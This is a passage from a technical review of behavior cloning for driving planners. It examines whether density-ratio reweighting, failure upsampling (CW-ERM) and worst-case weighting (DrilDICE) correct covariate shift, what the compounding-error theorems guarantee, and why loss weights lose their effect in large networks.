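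This conflicts with the Waymo results less than it seems to. A scene can be difficult for two planners but useful for training only one of them, perhaps because the other already copies the human well there and fails for a different reason. *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2026) also reports that, on nuPlan, a scene's difficulty, computed from features of the recording, measures something different from its estimated training value. It was also easier to improve the training data with Waymo's score, because leaving out some of the many scenes with no other traffic nearby could be enough.

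Noise may also explain part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues approximated each example's training value, and each planner was trained from a single random seed. Ranking the examples for two separately trained copies of the same planner would show how much agreement to expect when the design does not change. If those two rankings agreed closely, the low correlations between designs would be strong evidence that an example's training value depends on the planner.

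Some current systems choose scenes using the policy they are about to improve. Huang and colleagues scored their model's plans on 103,288 NAVSIM training samples and kept 4,910, or 4.8%, for further training. The model's plan scored zero on nearly half of those. Scoring one plan per sample takes much less compute than a full rollout, which makes it practical to build a new list for each policy.

Where full rollouts take too much compute, developers could use a shared score to pick the hardest tenth of scenes and run the new policy on those. For Waymo's data set, that would reduce simulated driving from about 14,000 hours to about 1,400. Developers would also need to run the policy on a random sample of the remaining scenes to find failures that earlier planners did not have.

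## When can reweighting recorded data correct covariate shift, and when can it not?

CW-ERM and Waymo's difficulty score both change how often recorded scenes appear in training, and developers tune the extra weight by trial and error. A formula from statistics gives the weight that corrects covariate shift exactly, but it works only for states that appear in the recordings, so reweighting cannot fix failures in states that were never recorded.

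### The weight that corrects the shift exactly

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed correcting covariate shift by multiplying the loss on each training example by how much more common its input is in use than in training. For a driving policy, this weight is the density ratio

$$r(s) = \frac{d_{\pi}(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)}$$

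where $d_{\pi}(s)$ is how often the learner $\pi$ meets state $s$ when it drives and $d_{\pi^*}(s)$ is how often the expert meets it. A ratio of 4 means that the learner meets the state four times as often.

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, show why the weight works. Applied to driving, with $\ell(s)$ for the learner's loss in state $s$, their derivation is:

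$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[r(s)\,\ell(s)\big] = \sum_s d_{\pi^*}(s)\,\frac{d_{\pi}(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)}\,\ell(s) = \sum_s d_{\pi}(s)\,\ell(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(s)\big]$$

The first step is to write out the average over the expert's states. The expert's frequency then cancels, which leaves the average over the learner's states, even though every example came from the expert's driving. The cancellation is valid only if the expert visits every state that the learner visits.

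Suppose a car can be at the centre of its lane, at the edge of its lane or off the road. The error rates in this example are invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which a policy makes errors most often where it has the least training data.

| | Lane centre | Lane edge | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's share of steps | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Learner's share of steps | 70% | 20% | 10% |
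| Density ratio | 0.74 | 4 | Infinite |
| Learner's error rate | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

On the expert's states, the learner's average error rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. Weighting by the density ratios raises the average to 0.47%, because errors at the edge count four times as much. The learner's true error rate when it drives is 5.47%. The missing 5 points all come from time off the road, where there are no recorded examples to weight.

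### Estimating the ratio

Developers do not know the density ratio, but with a simulator they can let the learner drive and compare the states it reaches with the recorded ones. Kimura and Hino describe several ways to estimate the ratio from such a comparison. One, least-squares importance fitting, chooses the function with the smallest average squared difference from the true ratio. The estimates become much less accurate when the learner's distribution of states is far from the recorded one, which is when a cloned policy most needs correcting.

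Even exact ratios can cause trouble in a small data set, because a few examples with large weights can dominate the average. Two alternatives limit this effect. One raises the ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the other replaces it with

$$\frac{r(s)}{1 - \lambda + \lambda\, r(s)}$$

which can never exceed $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the edge of the lane gets a weight of 2 under the first rule and 1.6 under the second, instead of 4. Training becomes steadier, but the weighted average no longer equals the learner's true average loss. Spencer and colleagues also use the power rule and choose the exponent by validation.

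### Three regimes

Whether these weights help depends on the policy class and the data. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases.

In the easy regime, the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly. With enough data, BC then recovers that policy, so the learner makes no errors that could lead it to unfamiliar states. Reweighting does not change the final policy, because a policy with zero loss in every state minimizes the average loss under any weights.

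In the "Goldilocks" regime, the network cannot match the expert everywhere, but the density ratio never exceeds a finite $C$. For example, the policy might lack an input the human relied on, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. Some errors are then unavoidable, and the weights influence where they occur.

In the hard regime, the network cannot match the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visited, where the ratio is infinite. Spencer and colleagues conclude that only further access to the expert can then rule out compounding errors. The lane example falls in this regime because 10% of the steps are off the road.

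### What the bounds promise

For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues prove that ordinary BC satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min\big(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon\big)$$

As before, $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate on the expert's states. The quantity $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

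The first term comes from summing the cost of the learner's errors over $T$ steps. At each step, the expected extra cost is at most $u$ times the learner's error rate on its own states. The learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, so that error rate is at most $C\varepsilon$ and the total is at most $TCu\varepsilon$. The second term is the general worst-case bound, which holds even if $C$ is infinite.

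Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which uses a simulator and existing recordings but asks the expert for no new labels. The version called ALICE-Cov multiplies the loss on each recorded state by an estimate of its density ratio. It satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + Tu(\varepsilon + \gamma)$$

where $\gamma$ is the average error of the estimated ratios. The factor $C$ has disappeared because the weights already account for how often the learner visits each state.

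Take the twelve-second scene with $T$ = 120, $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, $C$ = 10 and $u$ = 1:

| Method | Calculation | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| BC, general worst case | 120 × 120 × 0.001 | 14.4 |
| BC, ratio at most 10 | 120 × 10 × 0.001 | 1.2 |
| ALICE-Cov, perfect ratios | 120 × 0.001 | 0.12 |
| ALICE-Cov, $\gamma$ = 0.01 | 120 × (0.001 + 0.01) | 1.32 |

A small error in the ratios is enough to eliminate the advantage. In the lane example, the expert spends 5% of steps at the edge, so estimating the ratio there as 4.2 instead of 4 would by itself give $\gamma$ = 0.01.

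The theorem as printed defines $\gamma$ using the plain average of the errors, but the proof needs the average absolute error. In a plain average, overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Within the support, the true ratio averages exactly 1 over the expert's states. Ordinary BC, which gives every state a weight of 1, would therefore have $\gamma$ = 0 and appear to get the better guarantee without any reweighting.

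In the bound for BC, $\varepsilon$ is the plain error rate on the expert's states, but in the bound for ALICE-Cov it is the reweighted error rate, which gives more weight to states the learner visits often. The same policy can have a reweighted error rate up to $C$ times its plain one. If the reweighted rate were 0.01 instead of 0.001, ALICE-Cov's bound with perfect ratios would be 1.2, the same as for BC. The guarantee improves only if the second training run lowers the reweighted error, which may not happen if the network's error in those states is already as low as it can get.

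Driving can also make $u$ large. If one wrong action leads to a crash that the expert could not prevent, $u$ may approach the maximum total cost of 120. Even with perfect ratios, ALICE-Cov's bound is then 14.4, the same as the general worst case for BC. Spencer and colleagues give an example where recovery takes several steps, and both BC and ALICE can still incur an extra cost of around $T^2\varepsilon$. This agrees with their theorem if the expert never visits the states that require recovery, because the ratio is then infinite.

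The paper also analyses a loss from an earlier method called FAIL, which does not need a finite ratio. This loss penalises the learner if its actions lead to different states from those the expert reaches. But its guarantee holds only if the learner can always return to expert-like states in one step, which a car a metre off its line cannot do at ten steps a second.

Spencer and colleagues report no experimental gain for ALICE, because standard benchmarks left almost no room for one. They trained BC on 25 expert demonstrations for each of seven simulated control tasks. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, BC scored 4,605 and the expert 4,487. On Walker2d, a walking robot, BC scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. BC fell furthest short on Ant, a four-legged robot, where it scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, but BC's scores had a spread of about 1,800. Spencer and colleagues place these benchmarks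 in the easy regime and argue for harder ones, where the learner cannot match the expert exactly but the recordings still cover the states the learner reaches.

### How failure upsampling differs

Kumar and colleagues connect CW-ERM to density ratios, since both give more weight to data that matters more when the policy drives. They leave the theory of their method to future work. The connection is loose, because a density ratio measures how often the learner visits a state, whereas CW-ERM's weight depends on whether the learner failed somewhere in a scene.

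In the scene where the policy clips a stopped bus after eight seconds, for example, the policy and the human may have been in nearly the same states for the first six. Density ratios would be close to 1 for those six seconds and would change only as the car began to pull out, but CW-ERM gives all twelve seconds the same weight, w. Conversely, if a policy drifts to the edge of its lane in every scene without hitting anything, the density ratio at the edge is high, but CW-ERM upweights none of the scenes.

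CW-ERM's weights also take only two values, 1 and w, regardless of how much more often the learner visits a state. In the lane example, suppose that 4% of scenes end in failure and that the human spends 20% of the steps in those scenes at the edge. Failed scenes then contribute 0.8 percentage points of the 5% of data from the edge, and other scenes contribute 4.2. With w = 20, the share of edge data becomes

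$$\frac{20 \times 0.8 + 4.2}{20 \times 4 + 96} = \frac{20.2}{176} \approx 11.5\%$$

The share has more than doubled and is now closer to the learner's 20%. The share of off-road data stays at zero because there is none to copy.

| Weighting | Lane centre | Lane edge | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| CW-ERM, w = 20 | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| CW-ERM, w = 50 | 85.1% | 14.9% | 0% |
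| Exact density ratios | 77.8% | 22.2% | 0% |
| States the learner visits | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Raising w further would not reproduce the exact weights. Even if the training set contained only failed scenes, only 20% of it would come from the edge, because the human spends 20% of those scenes there. The exact weights give the edge a slightly higher share than the learner's own 20% because they divide all the training data between the two kinds of state in the recordings.

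The exact weights would also use the data more efficiently here. With them, 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 616, compared with about 183 for CW-ERM with w = 20, using the earlier formula and treating steps as independent. CW-ERM loses more because it puts a lot of weight on 4% of scenes, most of whose steps are in the centre of the lane.

Upweighting can even worsen covariate shift at the edge of the lane. If the policy fails mostly in slow queues, where the human spends only 2% of steps at the edge, w = 20 would lower the share of edge data from 5% to 3.7%. The copies might still teach the policy to handle queues.

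### Each new policy needs new weights

A density ratio is specific to one learned policy. Training with these weights produces a different policy, which visits different states. Suppose the second policy in the lane example spends only 12% of its steps at the edge. The correct weight there is now 2.4, so the original weight of 4 is too high. The second policy may also reach states that the first did not, such as stopping well short of a junction, and the original weights contain no information about those states.

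Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem because the weights and the policy depend on each other. Their theoretical solution is to train a separate policy for each time step. To find the states that the policy for step 10 will face, the developer runs the policies for steps 1 to 9 in the simulator. The developer then computes the weights for step 10 and trains that policy, which cannot change the states it starts from. A twelve-second scene would require 120 policies.

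Their more practical version trains a single policy in repeated rounds:

1. Let the current policy drive in the simulator and record the states it reaches.
2. Estimate the density ratios for this policy and use them to weight the losses on the expert's recordings.
3. Add these weighted losses to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Train the next policy on the combined losses, then return to the first step.
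5. After the last round, keep the policy that did best in validation.

Keeping the earlier losses prevents the weights from swinging back and forth. If the weight at the edge is 4 in the first round and 2.4 in the second, the third policy trains with their average, 3.2. The guarantee for this version requires strongly convex losses or special training methods, and ordinary neural network training generally meets neither condition.

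CW-ERM stops after one round of identification, so its weights reflect the failures of the identification policy rather than those of the final policy. Another round could show whether the final policy fixed the old failures but introduced new ones.

### Worst-case weights without a simulator

If developers have no simulator, they cannot observe which states the learner visits, but they can prepare for the worst plausible case. Seo, Lee and colleagues presented such a method, DrilDICE, at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*. Its objective is

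$$\min_{\pi} \max_{d} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[\ell(s)\big] - \alpha D_f(d \,\|\, d_D)$$

Here $d_D$ is the distribution of states in the recordings. The inner step searches for a distribution $d$ on which the current policy has a high loss, and the policy then trains to lower its loss there. The penalty $D_f$ grows as $d$ moves away from $d_D$, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

Without any limits, the worst case would put all the weight on the single state with the highest loss. DrilDICE therefore also requires that some policy could produce $d$. For instance, a state can be common only if the states that lead to it are common enough. The method checks this using the recorded state transitions.

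Seo and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world with four rooms. The expert spends only 8.9% of its time in one of the rooms, and in one setting they raised that room's share of the data to 40%. BC learned the right action in 26 of the room's 27 states but did worse elsewhere. They then computed weights from the BC policy's losses and trained a second policy with them. CW-ERM does much the same, but bases its weights on crashes instead of imitation errors. The average score rose from 88.5 to 95.0, where 100 is the expert's score, and the average over the worst quarter of runs rose from 55 to 80.

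DrilDICE had the highest average score in 28 of 30 simulated robot settings where the mix of training data had been changed, with five training runs in each setting. For Walker2d with one of the altered data sets, it scored 74, compared with 23 for BC. A simpler worst-case method without either restriction beat BC in only 8 of the 30 settings. Giving more weight to a policy's errors can therefore do harm if the weights imply visiting some states more often than a policy plausibly could.

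These experiments address a different shift from the one in CW-ERM. Seo and colleagues assume that the recordings contain the right actions but over-represent some of the expert's states and under-represent others. This can also happen in driving. Kumar and colleagues, for example, selected their scenes to include a variety of difficult situations instead of sampling human driving at random. DrilDICE also protects against the learner's own drift if the learner's states fall within the range of distributions it covers. But it trains only on recorded states, so it cannot teach the policy what to do off the road.

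*Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* (ICML 2026) notes that earlier methods in this family depend either on strict assumptions about coverage or on extra penalties that limit performance. It proposes a new way to combine expert recordings with recordings from worse policies. The added recordings can extend the support of the training data, which reweighting alone cannot do.

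### When do cloning errors compound at all?

Correcting covariate shift is less urgent if errors do not grow in the first place. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that for some problems they need not grow with the square of the number of steps. Their policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability given to the expert's action. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the policy class $\Pi$ contains the expert, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the learner falls short of the expert by at most

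$$8R \, \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The number of steps does not appear separately. If only the final outcome counts, $R$ can stay the same for longer drives. If every step can earn one unit, $R$ equals $T$, and the bound grows linearly.

The proof is about whole drives instead of single steps. The learner and the expert are in the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at least once during a drive is the same whichever of them is driving. A bound on what happens on the learner's own drives therefore follows from what it does on the expert's drives, without an extra factor of $T$.

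The result also requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as driving networks normally do. A policy with separate parameters for each step has more to learn on longer drives, so the quadratic growth returns. Human drivers also vary in how they act in identical situations. When an expert's actions are partly random in this way and every step can earn a reward, the number of drives needed can grow with the square of their length.

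Foster and colleagues' formula describes how errors grow, but it gives no useful safety figure for a large network. A network with a million 16-bit parameters can represent so many policies that $\log|\Pi|$ could be around 11 million. With 54,000 recorded scenes and $R$ = 120, the bound would be close to 200,000, while the largest possible loss is 120.

For driving, the more important limit is the assumption that the network can represent the expert. In the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), the learner saw less than the expert, and BC's shortfall depended strongly on task length. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence when the learner could match the expert. Together, these results suggest that compounding errors come more from a model that cannot match the expert than from too few recordings. This fits Spencer and colleagues' account, in which reweighting has a lasting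 role only outside the easy regime.

Continuous actions are a further difficulty because Foster and colleagues' theorem, like the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, relies on exact matches with a deterministic expert's actions, as Simchowitz and colleagues point out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also states that guarantees for a choice between a few actions do not carry over to continuous control. But errors don't always compound without a guarantee. Foster and colleagues found that error did not grow with task length on Walker2d, whose actions are continuous.

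In Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential worst case, though, the error can grow by a factor of $1.05^T$ (about 350 for $T$ = 120), up to a ceiling. The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same control inputs but look identical in the expert's recordings. A smooth policy that matches the recordings must respond somehow to small deviations, and any response amplifies them in at least one of the two systems. In an experiment on a similar system, the cloned policy's closed-loop cost rose during training even as its validation loss fell.

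Weights computed from the recordings cannot avoid this result, because it applies to every method, including DrilDICE, that learns only from expert data and produces a policy of this kind. The theorem does not directly cover methods with a simulator, since a learner that knows how the system responds can rule out policies that amplify deviations. CW-ERM has a simulator but records only whether the policy failed in each scene. The theorem therefore does not prove that CW-ERM must fail, but nothing in CW-ERM's second training run restricts it to policies that recover from small errors.

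Their exception for widely spread expert data also requires that the data be smoothly spread over the surrounding states, that the expert's own driving correct deviations, and that the training error be small enough. The error of plain BC then grows only polynomially with the number of steps. Adding small random disturbances to the expert's controls can produce such data, but adding copies of a recorded scene cannot.

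Recent work on robots suggests that developers should not count on errors shrinking on their own. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) examines policies that plan several actions at a time and finds few states in which errors clearly shrink. Where the measurements were conclusive, errors often grew. The paper recommends explicitly training policies to recover, for example with perturbed states. This fits the large effect of perturbation in the 2022 driving experiment.

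Error growth also depends on factors that reweighting the data does not change. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) studies robots with a controller that turns the policy's target positions into movement. Its bound on the probability of failure depends on the policy's validation loss multiplied by how strongly the controller amplifies errors, so a lower validation loss does not always make the robot safer. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy can reduce compounding errors by predicting the expert's actions from past states. A policy that acts on a delayed observation gets the same theoretical benefit as one that commits to several actions at once.

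### What is and is not guaranteed

The theorems guarantee the following, with each condition included:

- If the expert visits every state that a given learner visits, exact density ratios turn the average loss on the expert's states into that learner's average loss on its own states. After retraining, the ratios have to change with the learner.
- If the density ratio is at most $C$ and one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost, the extra cost of BC is at most $\min(TCu\varepsilon, T^2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is its error rate on the expert's states.
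- With a bounded estimate of the ratios for the final policy, ALICE-Cov's extra cost is at most $Tu(\varepsilon + \gamma)$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the final policy's reweighted error rate, and $\gamma$ is the average absolute error of the ratios.
- If the policy class contains a deterministic expert and the policy shares parameters across steps, BC with logarithmic loss has a bound that grows at most linearly with the length of the task. In practice this applies to discrete actions.
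- With continuous actions, BC avoids exponential growth if the expert's data is smoothly spread, the expert corrects deviations, both policies are smooth and the training error is small.

The theorems do not guarantee the following:

- CW-ERM has no proven bound on the final policy's cost that improves on ordinary BC, even with a perfect simulator and the best value of w.
- No weighting of the recordings supplies the right action in a state outside their support. A policy may still generalise correctly to such a state, but the weights do not ensure it.
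- A lower bound on extra cost for one method does not mean that it will have fewer collisions than another. These bounds limit the worst case, and a method with a weaker bound can still drive better.
- A single round of reweighting does not ensure that the weights suit the policy it produces.
- DrilDICE does not protect against a learner whose states fall outside the distributions it considers, and these always stay within the recorded states.

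## Does extra weight change what a large neural network learns?

CW-ERM's copies, Waymo's sampling and exact density ratios all depend on a network learning a different policy when the example weights change. Small models do, but a network large enough to fit every training example exactly may learn nearly the same policy whatever the weights, if it trains for long enough.

### A case to check by hand

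Take 1,000 scenes, of which 40 are in the error set, and reduce each to one number: 0 if the driver kept going and 1 if the driver braked. Suppose the target is 0 in the 960 ordinary scenes and 1 in the 40 failed ones. The simplest model ignores its inputs and outputs the same constant $c$ for every scene. Under squared error, the best constant is the weighted average of the targets:

$$c = \frac{40w}{960 + 40w}$$

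Under absolute error, the best constant is the weighted median, which has half the total weight on either side. The median stays at 0 until w passes 24, when the 40 failed scenes outweigh the other 960.

| w | Best constant, squared error | Best constant, absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 1 |

CW-ERM used absolute error. With that loss, w = 20 would change nothing for this model, while w = 25 would make it brake in all 1,000 scenes.

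If the model now has an input that shows whether a stopped bus is ahead, and only the 40 failed scenes contain one, it can output 1 when the input shows a bus and 0 otherwise. Its loss is then zero on every scene and stays zero when multiplied by any weight, so no value of w changes the answer. Weights set the trade-off between examples that the model cannot fit at the same time, and here it can fit them all.

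A driving network probably lies somewhere between these two models. Suppose it cannot distinguish six recordings, and the driver kept going in five ordinary ones but waited in the sixth, which is in the error set. Under absolute error, the policy still keeps going if the sixth recording has weight w = 4, but waits if w = 6.

### Weights fade as a network separates its training data

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256, and for each one trained the network for 1,000 epochs from each of nine random seeds.

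Early in training, networks with more weight on dogs labelled more of the test images as dogs. This effect faded, and by the end of training the weights had no clear relation to that share. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The 82% figure uses majority votes over the nine seeds, which removes some random variation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, changing the weights seems to have had little more effect than changing the seed.

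Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect fade when they classified points on a plane, where they could plot the boundary between the classes, and when they trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect faded even when they gave 5% of the photographs the wrong label, because the network memorised those labels too.

The effect of the extra weight took much longer to fade than a normal training run lasts. Developers usually train BERT on a task like this for 3 or 4 epochs, but its predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Some image networks needed up to 200 epochs before their test accuracy stopped changing.

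Removing photographs, by contrast, had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network favoured the other, and extra weight on the remaining photographs did not restore the balance. They suggest that the final network may depend only on where the training examples lie, regardless of how heavily each one is weighted. A copy of a failed scene lies where the original does, whereas a new recording of a similar scene lies somewhere else.

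Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, and the differences disappeared after about 230 epochs. Vo also tested covariate shift, which is closer to the driving problem, but that test was uninformative because accuracy on new images was about 50% with or without weights, no better than guessing between the two classes.

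### Why the weights lose their effect

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading in classifiers. Once a classifier has an example right, its loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, where the margin $m$ measures how far the output lies on the correct side. A weight on the loss is equivalent to a smaller margin:

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

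For w = 20, $\ln w$ is about 3, which is a large shift while margins are around 2. But the loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins, and a shift of 3 eventually becomes negligible. The examples closest to the boundary then determine where it lies.

For linear classifiers, Xu, Ye and Ruan prove that the remaining distance from this final boundary shrinks at least as fast as $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. This is consistent with how slowly the effect of the weights faded in the experiments. If no boundary separates the classes, the weights permanently affect the result, as they did for the constant.

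Planners usually predict numbers instead of classes. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for that case in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. A model with two parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and output $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ illustrates the idea. If the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 2, the parameters (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit it exactly. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1) because every gradient step changes both parameters by the same amount. A weight of 50 on this example makes the steps larger but does not change their direction.

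With more examples, each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the examples' inputs. From a given starting point, such steps can reach only one exact fit, as long as no example's inputs are a weighted sum of the others'. The weights therefore affect how training reaches that fit, but not the final parameters. Zhai and colleagues extend this result to very wide neural networks and to weights that change during training, provided each weight settles at a positive value, so their proof covers some methods that keep giving more weight to whatever the model currently gets wrong.

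The theorem assumes squared error and plain gradient descent. Its argument also works for absolute error if training reaches an exact fit, because each step is still a weighted sum of inputs. The argument does not apply directly to Adam, the training algorithm that Kumar and colleagues used, because Adam rescales each parameter's step separately. A network trained with Adam might therefore reach a different exact fit when the weights change. But in Byrd and Lipton's image experiment, the effect of the weights also faded with Adam.

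### What preserves the effect

Developers can stop training before the weights' effect fades, or they can keep the network from fitting the data exactly. L2 regularization, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss, is a common way to prevent an exact fit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularization restored part of the weights' effect. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also seemed to preserve some of it, though they could not establish why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help.

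A weak penalty is not enough for extra weight to have much effect. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a very wide network's training error still falls below $\varepsilon$ despite the penalty, its outputs differ from those of an unweighted network by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They illustrate this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits. Weighted and unweighted training reached the same parameters with a penalty strength of 0.1 and different ones with a strength of 10, but at 10 the model no longer fitted the images.

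This makes w harder to choose, because the effect of w = 20 depends on how strongly the developer regularizes the network. Even if the weights keep their effect, the results may not improve. Zhai and colleagues point to comparisons on real applications in which reweighting did not perform significantly better than ordinary training, even with early stopping.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines the effect of loss weights before it fades. The researchers trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without loss weights, the network could distinguish the common digits from each other by step 40 but needed 183 steps to distinguish the rare ones. With them, it had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

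They also analysed a simplified model with squared error. With $R$ common examples for each rare one and no weights, the model takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn the last distinction as the first, or 3.2 times for $R$ = 10. With weights proportional to one over the square root of each class's frequency, it takes only 1.13 times as long for $R$ = 10, and never more than 1.41 times for any $R$. The final model is the same with or without weights. If the same holds for a planner, upweighting a rare situation helps most when training would otherwise end before the policy had learned it.

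*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) concludes that training for long enough without weights can sometimes make up for imbalanced data.

Weights also matter more in models with fewer parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies the best loss weights for retraining only a network's last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example. Qiu and colleagues' method for classifiers also applies its weights when retraining the last layer. A developer could try this with a planner by keeping the earlier layers fixed and retraining the last one with extra weight on failed scenes. However, this could change only how the policy uses features it has already learned.

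### Copies or larger losses?

An and colleagues show that copying examples and multiplying their loss give the same average gradient, but multiplying the loss can make the gradient vary much more from step to step.

With w = 20, the failed scenes among the 1,000 should have 45% of the influence. If they are copied, 45% of random draws come from failed scenes, and every draw counts equally. Loss weights leave that share at 4%, but each failed scene drawn counts 11.4 times as much as the average draw, and each other scene counts 0.57 times as much. If individual gradients are about the same size, the mean squared gradient is 5.5 times as large with loss weights as with copies. This ratio equals 1,000 divided by 183, the effective sample size for w = 20. Copying removes this extra noise from the training steps, but the data still contains only 40 different failed scenes.

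The noise can push training away from a good solution. An and colleagues constructed a loss with two minima, one for each group of examples. The better minimum belongs to a group that should have 60% of the influence but makes up only 10% of the data. Near that minimum, each training step multiplies the average squared distance from it by

$$1 - 2\eta a + \eta^2 a \;\; \text{(copies)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 2\eta a + \frac{\eta^2 a^2}{f} \;\; \text{(loss weights)}$$

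where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a$ = 0.6 is the share the group should have and $f$ = 0.1 is its share of the data. For $\eta$ = 0.5, the factors are 0.55 and 1.30. With copies, training settles at the better minimum. With loss weights, the distance grows, and in the simulation training moved to the worse minimum within a few steps. Any learning rate below one-third would make the weighted version stable here. In a second example, though, weighted training left the better minimum even at a learning rate of 0.12.

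They also compared the methods on predicting house prices, which, like planning, is a regression problem. They trained a small network with Adam for 400 epochs and averaged the results over ten runs. Resampling reduced the mean squared error by 23% compared with no correction, while loss weights reduced it by 10 to 13%. Both corrections therefore still had an effect after 400 epochs, possibly because the network could not fit the prices exactly.

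Copying rare examples can speed up learning, but it can also cause overfitting. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on about 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. Sampling the Romanian pairs more often produced steadier gradients than weighting their loss more heavily (a variance of 0.62 versus 2.25), and the model learned faster. In a similar experiment with French in place of Czech, sampling the Romanian pairs much more often made the model overfit them before it had finished learning French. With enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss.

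Li and colleagues therefore upsample heavily at first and later return to the natural proportions. Waymo's schedule instead started with equal sampling and gradually shifted towards difficult scenes. Li and colleagues' schedule might suit CW-ERM better, since its error sets can be small enough for the policy to memorise, but nobody appears to have tried it.

Large batches reduce the noise from loss weights, but may not be enough when failures are rare. Kumar and colleagues used batches of 4,096 examples. If 42 of 54,000 scenes are in the error set, as estimated earlier for front collisions, a random batch of that size contains about three examples from the error set. Loss weights with w = 50 would count each of those three 50 times, whereas copying the scenes would put about 150 such examples in the batch.

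### Does the effect survive in a driving policy?

The clearest measurement comes from Waymo's adaptive-sampling experiment, where the benefit disappeared once Bronstein and colleagues cancelled the extra weight on difficult scenes. The weights evidently mattered for that policy, but it also learned by driving in simulation, so the result may not hold for pure behavior cloning. Lu and colleagues improved a cloned policy by training it on only the hardest tenth of scenes. However, they did this by removing the other scenes, and in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples had a lasting effect even when weighting them did not.

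Kumar and colleagues report no training error for CW-ERM, so it is unknown how closely their planner fitted its training scenes. Several features of their training make an exact fit unlikely, but this is an inference. The differences in driving that they found could be due to chance and so do not show that the weights had an effect.

The effect of extra weight may fade more slowly in a planner than in a classifier because the planner is trained with a regression loss. A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, while a planner has to match every recorded number. Under absolute error, an example's gradient is also as large when the policy is a centimetre off as when it is a metre off. Extra copies of a scene can therefore still affect the policy's behaviour there, even if it already imitates the scene well. The effect could still fade eventually, since the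 theorem by Zhai and colleagues applies to regression.

Human drivers also act differently in situations that look the same to the policy. If the inputs are identical, no network can fit both drivers, and the scene weights determine how closely it fits each one. But recorded scenes nearly always differ in some detail, such as the position of a parked car, and a large network could use those details to memorise each driver's choice. Byrd and Lipton found, using mislabelled photographs, that noise alone does not preserve the effect of weights.

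Training length is a better reason to expect an effect. If every tenth of a second of driving is one example, the final policy's 40 epochs come to about 63,000 steps for the original data, compared with about 625,000 in the cat and dog experiment. The driving data set was also far larger, with about 6.5 million examples instead of 10,000. The planner could still have fitted some failed scenes closely, because it trained on each of them 2,000 times with w = 50.

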